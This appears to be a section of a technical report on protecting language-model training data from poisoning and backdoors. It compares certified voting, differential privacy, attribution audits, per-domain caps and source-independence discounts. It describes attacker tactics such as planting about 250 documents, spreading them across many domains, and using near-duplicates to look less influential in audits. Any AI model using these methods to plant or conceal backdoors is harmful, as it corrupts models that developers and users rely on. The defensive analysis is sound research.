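Some defences certify each answer against a fixed number of poisoned items. In Levine and Feizi's method, a fixed rule assigns every training item to one of many parts, the developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on the answer. A planted item reaches only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. A lead of $v$ votes is safe against fewer than $v/2$ planted items. With 3,000 models, the method certified correct answers for half of the test images of handwritten digits against 509 added or removed items. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best such figure was nine. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the idea to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use equally among 500 copies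 of a 1-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples to make the system call a different tool, almost exactly the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates also cover backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

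### When the number of items decides

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned items rather than their share of the corpus, a bound on average error gives no useful protection on the triggered prompt. Differential privacy with a small enough $\varepsilon$ per item protects that prompt, as does a vote with a large enough lead. Both limit the effect of a given number of items, so neither guarantee weakens as the corpus grows.

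Both lose accuracy or need much more computation when the guarantee must cover 250 items. VaultGemma lost much of its accuracy at $\varepsilon=2$, and $\varepsilon=0.004$ would need far more noise or far larger batches. On a single graphics processor, the 500 tool-using models took 150 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but takes more hardware.

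For preference data, Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 models, which limits any certificate to about ten items. Simple voting guaranteed an unchanged first token against nine poisoned comparisons for between 10% and 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Rando and Tramèr's attack used 212 poisoned comparisons to corrupt a reward model.

Pretraining would be even harder to protect. A vote that is safe against 250 poisoned documents needs at least 501 models, all in agreement. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 501 models would give each about 12 billion, enough for a model with 600 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A true fact that appears in 50 documents would reach at most 50 of these models and could easily lose the vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* implies that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the separate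 models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, so a much better method may not exist.

Voting may protect much better in practice than its certificate indicates, because the certificate assumes that one poisoned item gives the attacker full control of a model. If controlling each model instead took 250 poisoned documents, an attacker whose documents were spread at random among the 501 models would need about 125,000 to control half of them.

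Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen company or political topic. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.7% of the time when 20 models voted. About 10% of each voting model's data was still poisoned, but each had only a twentieth as many poisoned items as the single model. The drop fits an attack whose success depends on the number of poisoned items rather than their share, though a vote would also suppress an answer that slightly fewer than half of the models favour.

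Both guarantees can also be stated per contributor. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users where the developer knows which data belong to whom. At $\varepsilon=2$ per contributor, someone with 250 documents could multiply the probability of an answer by at most 7.4, apart from the effect of $\delta$. A developer could also assign all of a contributor's documents to the same voting model, so they affect only one vote. But in both cases the developer must know who wrote each document, and an attacker who publishes under 250 names would still count as 250 contributors.

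## Auditing a contributor's influence with training-data attribution

If guaranteeing a limit on every contributor's influence is impractical, a developer could train the model as usual and then measure how each contributor's data affected it. Because this audit would not have to infer influence from a contributor's share of the data, it might identify someone who supplied a billionth of the data but whose data determines the model's answer to one question.

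The direct way to measure a contributor's pointwise influence, as defined earlier, is to retrain the model without their data and compare its answers with the original model's. This takes a complete training run per contributor. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training items caused a given output, usually without retraining for each item.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an item from slopes and curvatures alone. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ items. Let $f$ be the output that the auditor asks about, such as the probability of a certain answer, and let $\ell_k$ be the loss on item $k$. Removing item $k$ changes the output by about

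$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ measures how strongly the item pulled on each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the parameters move when the item's pull is removed. They move further where the loss is flat, because few other items constrain them there. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ then converts this movement into a change in the output.

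With one parameter, each of these is a single number. Suppose a model consists only of its prediction $\theta$ and is trained on ten restaurant ratings, nine of 0.5 and one of 1. If the loss on a rating $x$ is $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$, training settles at the mean, 0.55. The curvature is 1, and so is $\nabla f$, because the output is $\theta$ itself. For the rating of 1, the gradient is $0.55-1=-0.45$, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the output by $-0.45/10=-0.045$. The mean falls by 0.05. The formula is slightly off because it uses the combined curvature of all ten losses, which is 10, while the nine that remain have a combined curvature of 9.

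Suppose the ten ratings are part of a million training items, and the rest are unrelated to $\theta$. The average curvature falls to 0.00001, its inverse rises to 100,000, and the prediction is again $-0.045$. Unrelated data don't affect the prediction, as in the counting model, so an influence function can in principle identify a contributor with a tiny share of the data and a large effect.

For a language model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. The usual derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which language model training does not do. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proves that the formula can still work under weaker conditions if training runs for long enough. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao et al.,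 2024) raises the more basic objection that a change in the parameters need not change what the model does.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did to estimate memorisation. Few developers could train thousands of language models, but retraining a smaller number is enough to test a method that uses less compute.

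In the standard test of an attribution method, researchers repeatedly remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and record its output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these outputs and the ones the method predicted. It is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. Only the order counts, so a method that understates every effect a thousandfold can still score 1. An auditor who wants to know how large someone's influence is therefore can't rely on a high LDS alone.

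Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, greatly improved on earlier scores by differentiating through the training process. Their program works backwards from the finished model's output through every update, calculating how the output would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more or less. For a small image classifier, the score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

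MAGIC estimates a causal effect, but it takes three to five times as much compute per output as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that reduce this computation. One backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of many outputs, so the methods run a few well-chosen mixtures and estimate the individual scores from them. Both did better than existing alternatives at the goals they were designed for, on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

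Pretraining from scratch is a harder case. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping them prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's LDS was 0.86 to 0.99.

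Such a window is poorly suited to auditing few-sample poisoning. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread at random over 30,518 steps, a window of 100 steps would contain fewer than one of them on average. Even if it contained one, an auditor could measure that document's effect accurately and learn little about the other 249.

### Matching text

Searching the training data for matching text takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's open models and finds phrases that appear word for word in that model's training data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole corpus. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to the final training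 stages, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document is not evidence that the document caused the answer. A thousand pages may contain the same phrase, and the model might still have written it if any one of them had been left out of training. The tool can also miss the real source if the wording differs. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool traced longer pieces of code poorly after the variables were renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

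Methods that do not need exact matches have a similar weakness. A method in *DataDignity* (2026) ranked the source document in its top ten results for about 77% of plain queries but only 14% to 22% of indirect ones. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training data.

Gradients can help find relevant training documents when their wording is misleading. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the training documents behind a fact with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, then tested how well different methods found those documents. Keyword search found 24% to 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, while comparing the directions of gradients found 49% to 63%.

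### Differences between training runs

Suppose a planted backdoor takes hold in half of all training runs, as can happen near a threshold. The attacker's average pointwise influence on triggered prompts is then 0.5, but the released model either has the backdoor or does not. MAGIC estimates influence on a particular model by keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed, which suits an investigation of a released product. A contributor deciding whether to lie does not know how the next run will turn out, so their incentive depends on the average over runs.

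An average over training runs can also hide a risk. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose measuring how an item changes the whole distribution of results over those runs. In a small regression problem, removing the item with the largest effect on the distribution changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. A different item had the largest effect on the average. The researchers also point out that removing one item from a large dataset usually changes the results less than chance does, so it takes many runs to see the effect. Their experiments used small models.

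Lee and colleagues found that scores for individual pieces of text were very inconsistent between runs. When they changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole types of data, such as worked examples, did recur. Audits of contributors may therefore be more reliable than audits of single items, although each type of arithmetic data made up roughly an eighth of the corpus, far more than most contributors supply.

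### Finding planted items

Several experiments have tested attribution on data that researchers poisoned themselves, so they knew which items were poisoned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data with one, three or five triggers. They gave each method a triggered prompt and checked whether the training item it ranked highest had the same trigger. They compared influence methods with a simpler technique that ranks training items by how closely the model's internal activations on them resemble its activations on the prompt.

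| Number of triggers | Influence methods | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% to 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 31% to 52% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% to 43% | 96% to 100% |

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Gradient methods did poorly at finding them, while a method based on internal representations reached nearly 100% precision. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that influence methods had trouble finding backdoored images that made up 1% of a training set, while the paper's own method found nearly all of them.

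Activation matching is less accurate when the clean data contain examples that resemble the unsafe ones. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one in this test. In an 8-billion-parameter model, activation matching scored 0.99, but 0.59 when the harmless data included refusals of similar unsafe requests. Across the three models tested, gradient methods fell from 0.37–0.70 to 0.23–0.52. The best safety classifier, which only reads each example, stayed at about 0.82. But such a classifier would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model answer politely in German, because nothing in the examples looks unsafe.

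The audit's results also depend on which model output the auditor traces. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports a backdoor test in which one gradient method scored 0.30 on the same measure when it traced the model's margin between possible answers. When it traced the loss on the accompanying explanation, it scored 0.09, slightly below the 0.11 for random ranking.

Attribution can also find suspicious ratings. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 comparisons after changing 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. Their method ranked a random altered comparison as more suspicious than a random unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing. In the original human ratings, reviewers judged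 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons mislabelled, against 13 of 100 random ones. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took a minute and a half.

This method needs trustworthy comparisons that represent the bias in question. To find a preference for long answers, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was short. As few as 50 could be enough, but using a set from a different source lowered the result from 80% to 62%. Someone who does not suspect a particular bias would not know which comparisons to collect.

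All these experiments poisoned a far larger share of their data than a pretraining attack needs to. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combined influence scores with a check of each example's behaviour to find poisoned data for text summarisation. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, it caught more than 86% of the poisoned ones, and more than 88% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. The same rate would wrongly flag roughly 100 million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, alongside at most 250 planted ones.

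### Groups and manipulated scores

A contributor usually supplies many items, and the standard estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this sum ignores interactions between the items. The German backdoor described earlier is an extreme case, because neither contribution had any effect without the other.

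Sums can fail badly even in the one-parameter example. Let $k$ planted items pull $\theta$ towards 1 and $m$ genuine items pull it towards 0. Training settles at $k/(k+m)$, and removing all the planted items would lower the output to 0, so their true joint influence is $k/(k+m)$. The influence function gives each planted item a score of $m/(k+m)^2$, and the sum of these scores is

$$\frac{km}{(k+m)^2}$$

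With ten genuine items, the two compare as follows.

| Planted items | True joint influence | Sum of influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Adding up the influence scores of individual pages understates their combined influence when the pages are near-duplicates, because removing one changes little while the others remain. Someone who filled a data void with 250 such pages would appear less influential than someone who planted a single page. Removing all 250 and retraining would measure their combined influence correctly, but only if the auditor knew which pages to group together.

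Lee and colleagues saw a related failure in a real model. Worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces of text, so their average score was close to zero. Yet the model solved none of 200 test problems after the researchers removed all the worked examples, compared with 148 after they removed an equal amount of random data. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which explains part of the drop.

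Contributors may also try to change their scores, especially if money depends on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) studies schemes that pay people according to the measured value of their data. An attacker could raise the payment to between 185% and 643% of its original level by altering data in ways that are hard to notice. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) likewise shows how to change the influence scores of chosen items. These attackers wanted to look more influential, whereas a poisoner would prefer to look less influential, which the table suggests repetition alone might achieve.

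### What an audit can establish

Attribution is most useful when somebody has already noticed a bad output. Suppose users complain that a chatbot repeats a false claim about a company. The developer would first check whether the claim came from a web search. If it didn't, a text search can list the training documents that contain the claim, and activation matching can rank the fine-tuning examples. Neither method shows which of these caused the output. To test that, the developer can group them by source, remove one group at a time, retrain, and see whether the claim disappears.

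Retraining is practical for the later stages, which use relatively little data. For pretraining, the developer would probably have to run the test on a smaller model, and the result might not carry over to the larger one. Rating data are promising for routine checks, because the datasets are small and the developer or its vendor can usually tell which rater made each comparison. A rater whose comparisons repeatedly appear among the most suspicious would deserve a closer look, though sincere but unusual preferences could produce the same pattern.

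No current method can certify that every contributor's influence is small. The auditor would have to measure influence on the right prompt, and a backdoor's trigger is secret. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it, and running MAGIC separately on each would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. Contributors may also coordinate, so the auditor would have to check groups too, and even 1,000 people form about 500,000 pairs, before counting larger groups.

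## Limits per domain and discounts for sources that are not independent

A developer can also limit each contributor's influence before training by controlling how much text from each source enters the corpus. This requires no new training method and no audit of the finished model. Developers already reweight their data heavily, but they do so to raise test scores rather than to limit influence.

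### How developers assemble a training mixture

The web data for Olmo 3 began as 252.6 billion pages from 104 releases of Common Crawl. *Olmo 3* reports that filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them. The team then deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining pages, kept one page from each cluster of near-copies, and cut long passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers. Removing these copies limits the influence of a source that publishes the same text many times, but each paraphrase still counts as a separate page.

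The team set the weight of each topic by training many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitting a regression that predicts test performance from the mixture. The mixture with the best predicted performance strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, better pages appear more often. In one example, the team discards the lowest-scoring 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times.

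The weights also differ between types of source. The last column below divides the tokens in the mix by the tokens available.

| Type of text in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Educational code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
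| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |
| General web pages | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.6 |

A sentence on a mathematical page therefore has about eight times the weight of one on an average web page.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, but this barely improved the models they trained. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the data they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online can appear up to 96 times. Common Crawl also aims to capture popular pages more often, which further raises the weight of established sites.

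Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, the tool that sorts Olmo 3's pages by topic. It can also sort them into 24 formats, such as tutorials, news articles and comment sections. Choosing weights for topics and formats raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. When searching for the best weights, the researchers capped each category at 6.5 times its original share of the corpus to avoid running out of documents. They considered individual websites too fine a division. Their sample of 200 billion tokens contained 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

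The main descriptions of these recipes mention no limit on how many documents one website can supply.

### A cap on each domain

A per-domain cap would limit how many documents each site can contribute, and it requires only a count of each site's documents, not a learned weight for every site. The cap has to be a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the corpus, because a small percentage of a large corpus can still be millions of pages. In C4, an older web corpus, even the largest website made up less than 0.05% of the data, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), but 0.05% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated pages is almost 5 million pages.

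If the model sees each document once, a cap of 249 documents keeps a domain below the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. If the developer repeats favoured documents up to seven times and each repeat counts in full, the cap has to be 35. In a corpus built like FineWeb, with 96 snapshots, the cap would be two pages per snapshot, because three could add up to 288 appearances. A cautious developer would set a lower cap, since the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, and nobody tested the numbers in between. If each document can appear seven times, staying within 100 appearances allows 14 documents.

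A cap on the number of documents also does little against long ones. In Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues' *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German university websites, ten domains supply 36% of the tokens from web pages but only 5% of the documents. Their documents are therefore roughly ten times as long as the rest, on average. A developer would need a token limit as well, perhaps 168,000, the combined length of the 100 poisoned documents that had no effect.

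A limit per domain would not affect most websites. Common Crawl's totals for a crawl in early 2025 average about 61 pages per domain. Large sites would lose nearly all their pages, as Common Crawl's figures for a later crawl show. A host here is a full address, such as that of a single blog, and one domain can contain many hosts.

| Domain | Pages | Hosts | Kept with a cap of 249 per domain | Most that 249 per host could keep |
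|---|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19.4 million | 243,824 | 0.001% | 100% |
| wikipedia.org | 4.3 million | 368 | 0.006% | 2.1% |
| nih.gov (US medical research) | 637,000 | 297 | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| substack.com | 266,000 | 41,284 | 0.09% | 100% |

The ten largest domains hold only 1.6% of the pages in that crawl, so capping them would remove little of it, but the loss would include most of an encyclopedia. The cap would also remove at least three quarters of the documents from each of the 18,500 larger sites in Wettig and colleagues' sample.

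Capping each domain's documents about any one subject would remove far fewer legitimate pages than capping its total. Wikipedia's millions of pages mostly cover different subjects, so few would exceed the cap, but it could still limit an attacker who publishes 250 pages about an invented village on one domain. Today's topic labels are far too broad for this, since each covers an average of 400 million Olmo 3 pages. A developer would have to group documents by the specific name or claim they discuss.

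### Counting agreeing documents as fewer

Source-independence weighting also groups documents by claim, but it gives them less weight when they share an origin, whatever domain they are on. The arithmetic comes from averaging. Suppose $n$ documents each estimate the same quantity, every estimate has error variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two documents have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

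$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent documents would have variance $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of documents:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 250 documents with a correlation of 0.9, the denominator is 225.1, so together they count as about 1.1 documents.

| Correlation | 250 documents count as | 10,000 documents count as |
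|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of documents can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the average correlation between pages, so publishing more pages eventually gains an attacker almost nothing. A set of pages of any size needs an average correlation below 0.01 to count as 100 documents.

In the counting model from earlier, 250 planted documents competing with five independent genuine ones give the planted answer 98% of the weight. The discount counts the 250 as 1.1 documents, which lowers that share to 18%. If no genuine documents exist, the planted answer still has all the weight, and the defence depends on 1.1 documents being too few to teach the behaviour. They probably are, since 100 were too few in the pretraining experiments. A developer could apply the discount by keeping one document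 from the group or by reducing each document's weight in the training loss, but nobody knows whether 250 copies with reduced weight teach a model as little as one copy at full weight.

### Where the discount comes from

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, when Leslie Kish popularised it for surveys with several respondents from the same neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten of them give a pollster less information than ten people from different towns.

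Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in 2018, has a closely related problem. It is a way to share out a pool of public money among projects according to private donations. A project that receives donations $c_1, c_2, \dots$ gets a total of

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\dots\right)^2$$

If one person gives $250, the project gets $250, with no subsidy, but if 250 people give $1 each, it gets $62,500. The rule is meant to reward broad support, but one person can get the same subsidy by splitting $250 across 250 false accounts. Buterin later suggested calculating the subsidy as a sum over pairs of donors and reducing the amount each pair adds the more their donations overlap across projects, so that donors who always back the same projects count as little more than one donor.

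Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its central model predicts how rater $u$ will judge note $n$ as

$$\mu + a_u + b_n + f_u\,g_n$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $a_u$ is the rater's general generosity, and $f_u g_n$ measures how well the note's slant fits the rater's outlook. Whatever approval remains goes into $b_n$, and X publishes a note only if $b_n$ is high enough. A thousand approving votes from one political camp mostly raise the estimate of the note's slant. Applied to training data, the same method would give little weight to a claim that only like-minded websites repeat.

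No published work seems to test either discount on a language model's training data. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines a similar discount for AI agents that store memories of past conversations, in which the system ranks a memory lower if it arrived through an untrusted channel. This ranking affects what an agent looks up, not what a model learns, and it depends on trust in the channel rather than on whether memories share an origin.

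Deduplication is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of such a discount, since removing all but one copy amounts to setting $r=1$ for identical text. In FineWeb, however, pages that appear many times tend to be better than pages that appear once, and the Olmo team likewise treats a high number of duplicates as a weak sign of quality. A discount on repetition could therefore remove some of the best text along with the poison.

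### Many domains, shared platforms and honest agreement

A per-domain cap is weak because domains are cheap to register. With a cap of 249, an attacker needs only a second domain to get past 250 documents. The Pravda network, with roughly 150 sites, could supply about 37,350 documents under that cap. It would stay below 250 only if each site were limited to one document. Comments planted on other people's pages are already spread over many domains.

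A domain is also a poor stand-in for an author. Hugging Face points out that blogspot.com combines all the blogs on Google's Blogger service. A cap on the whole domain makes hundreds of thousands of writers compete for 249 places. Capping each host avoids this, but lets anyone get another allowance by opening another free blog.

Source-independence weighting avoids both problems if the developer can estimate $r$, which is difficult. The formula uses the correlation between documents' errors, but a developer mostly sees only whether documents agree. If 250 people independently write that a bridge has closed, they agree because it has closed. A discount based on agreement alone would reduce the weight of their documents even though they are independent and correct.

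Database researchers had to detect copying between sources when they merged conflicting facts from many websites. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) used shared mistakes as the main evidence of copying, because independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same error. This works when the developer can identify false statements by comparing them with other sources, which isn't possible on a topic with one honest source or none.

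Some honest repetition shares an origin. Hundreds of pharmacy websites may copy one official warning about a drug, and the copies add little evidence beyond the original. But a model also needs repetition to learn. Lu and Zhang's models recalled few facts that appeared eight times or fewer, so a model that sees the warning once may not remember it. A developer could use the effective number to decide whether a claim is well enough supported, and then repeat the accepted claim as often as the model needs to learn it.

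The discount could also leave small communities with almost no influence. Suppose 200 people with a rare disease write about a treatment, and their accounts have a correlation of 0.3 because they share a forum and a few doctors. Another 10,000 people with little in common, whose accounts have a correlation of 0.001, write the opposite. The discount reduces the patients' documents to the equivalent of 3.3 independent ones and the others' to 909, so the patients' share falls from 2% to 0.4%. The patients may be repeating each other's mistakes, or they may be the only people who know the truth about the treatment. The agreement rule in Community Notes has the same drawback, because a true statement that only one group can confirm will look partisan.

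Finally, both methods of grouping by claim require a recognisable claim. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers, which contained no claims, to teach a model to answer in German.

### Provenance, authenticated authors and selective corroboration

Better records would make several of these judgements easier. When Idahl and colleagues merge identical texts, they keep every address and date at which each text appeared, and they suggest that users correct the imbalance between hosts when sampling. With such records, a developer could see that 200 pages went online in the same week on sites with no earlier history. That would suggest a common origin regardless of the pages' content, although a new charity campaign would produce the same pattern.

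Graf and colleagues propose provenance-aware filtering, which would flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest separating comments from the main text before filtering, and comparing snapshots of a page to find new comments. They have not tested any of these measures. Stripping comments is the simplest, but it would also discard the corrections and first-hand advice that readers leave under articles.

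Website owners could require people to log in before they comment. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' data, so changing its default settings could affect much of the web. But one person can hold many accounts. Requiring verified identities would make this harder, but it would exclude people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as whistleblowers. A developer could treat verified authorship as evidence of independence without requiring it for inclusion in the training data.

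Well-known sites could get a higher cap, which would keep most of Wikipedia. Links from other sites are one measure of a site's standing, but according to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, networks of spam pages can inflate PageRank, the best-known link-based measure. Harmonic centrality, which depends on how few links separate a site from all the others, is harder to manipulate. A higher cap would also let through more poisoned text from anyone who can edit a trusted site.

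The drawbacks of requiring independent sources, like those of limiting single examples, shrink most when a developer applies the requirement only to dangerous subjects. For commands that an agent might run, Hu and colleagues recommend using trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight, but they consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical because no developer can guarantee clean data. A monitor that stops an agent from downloading and running a stranger's code works equally well whether the instruction came from one contributor or 250.
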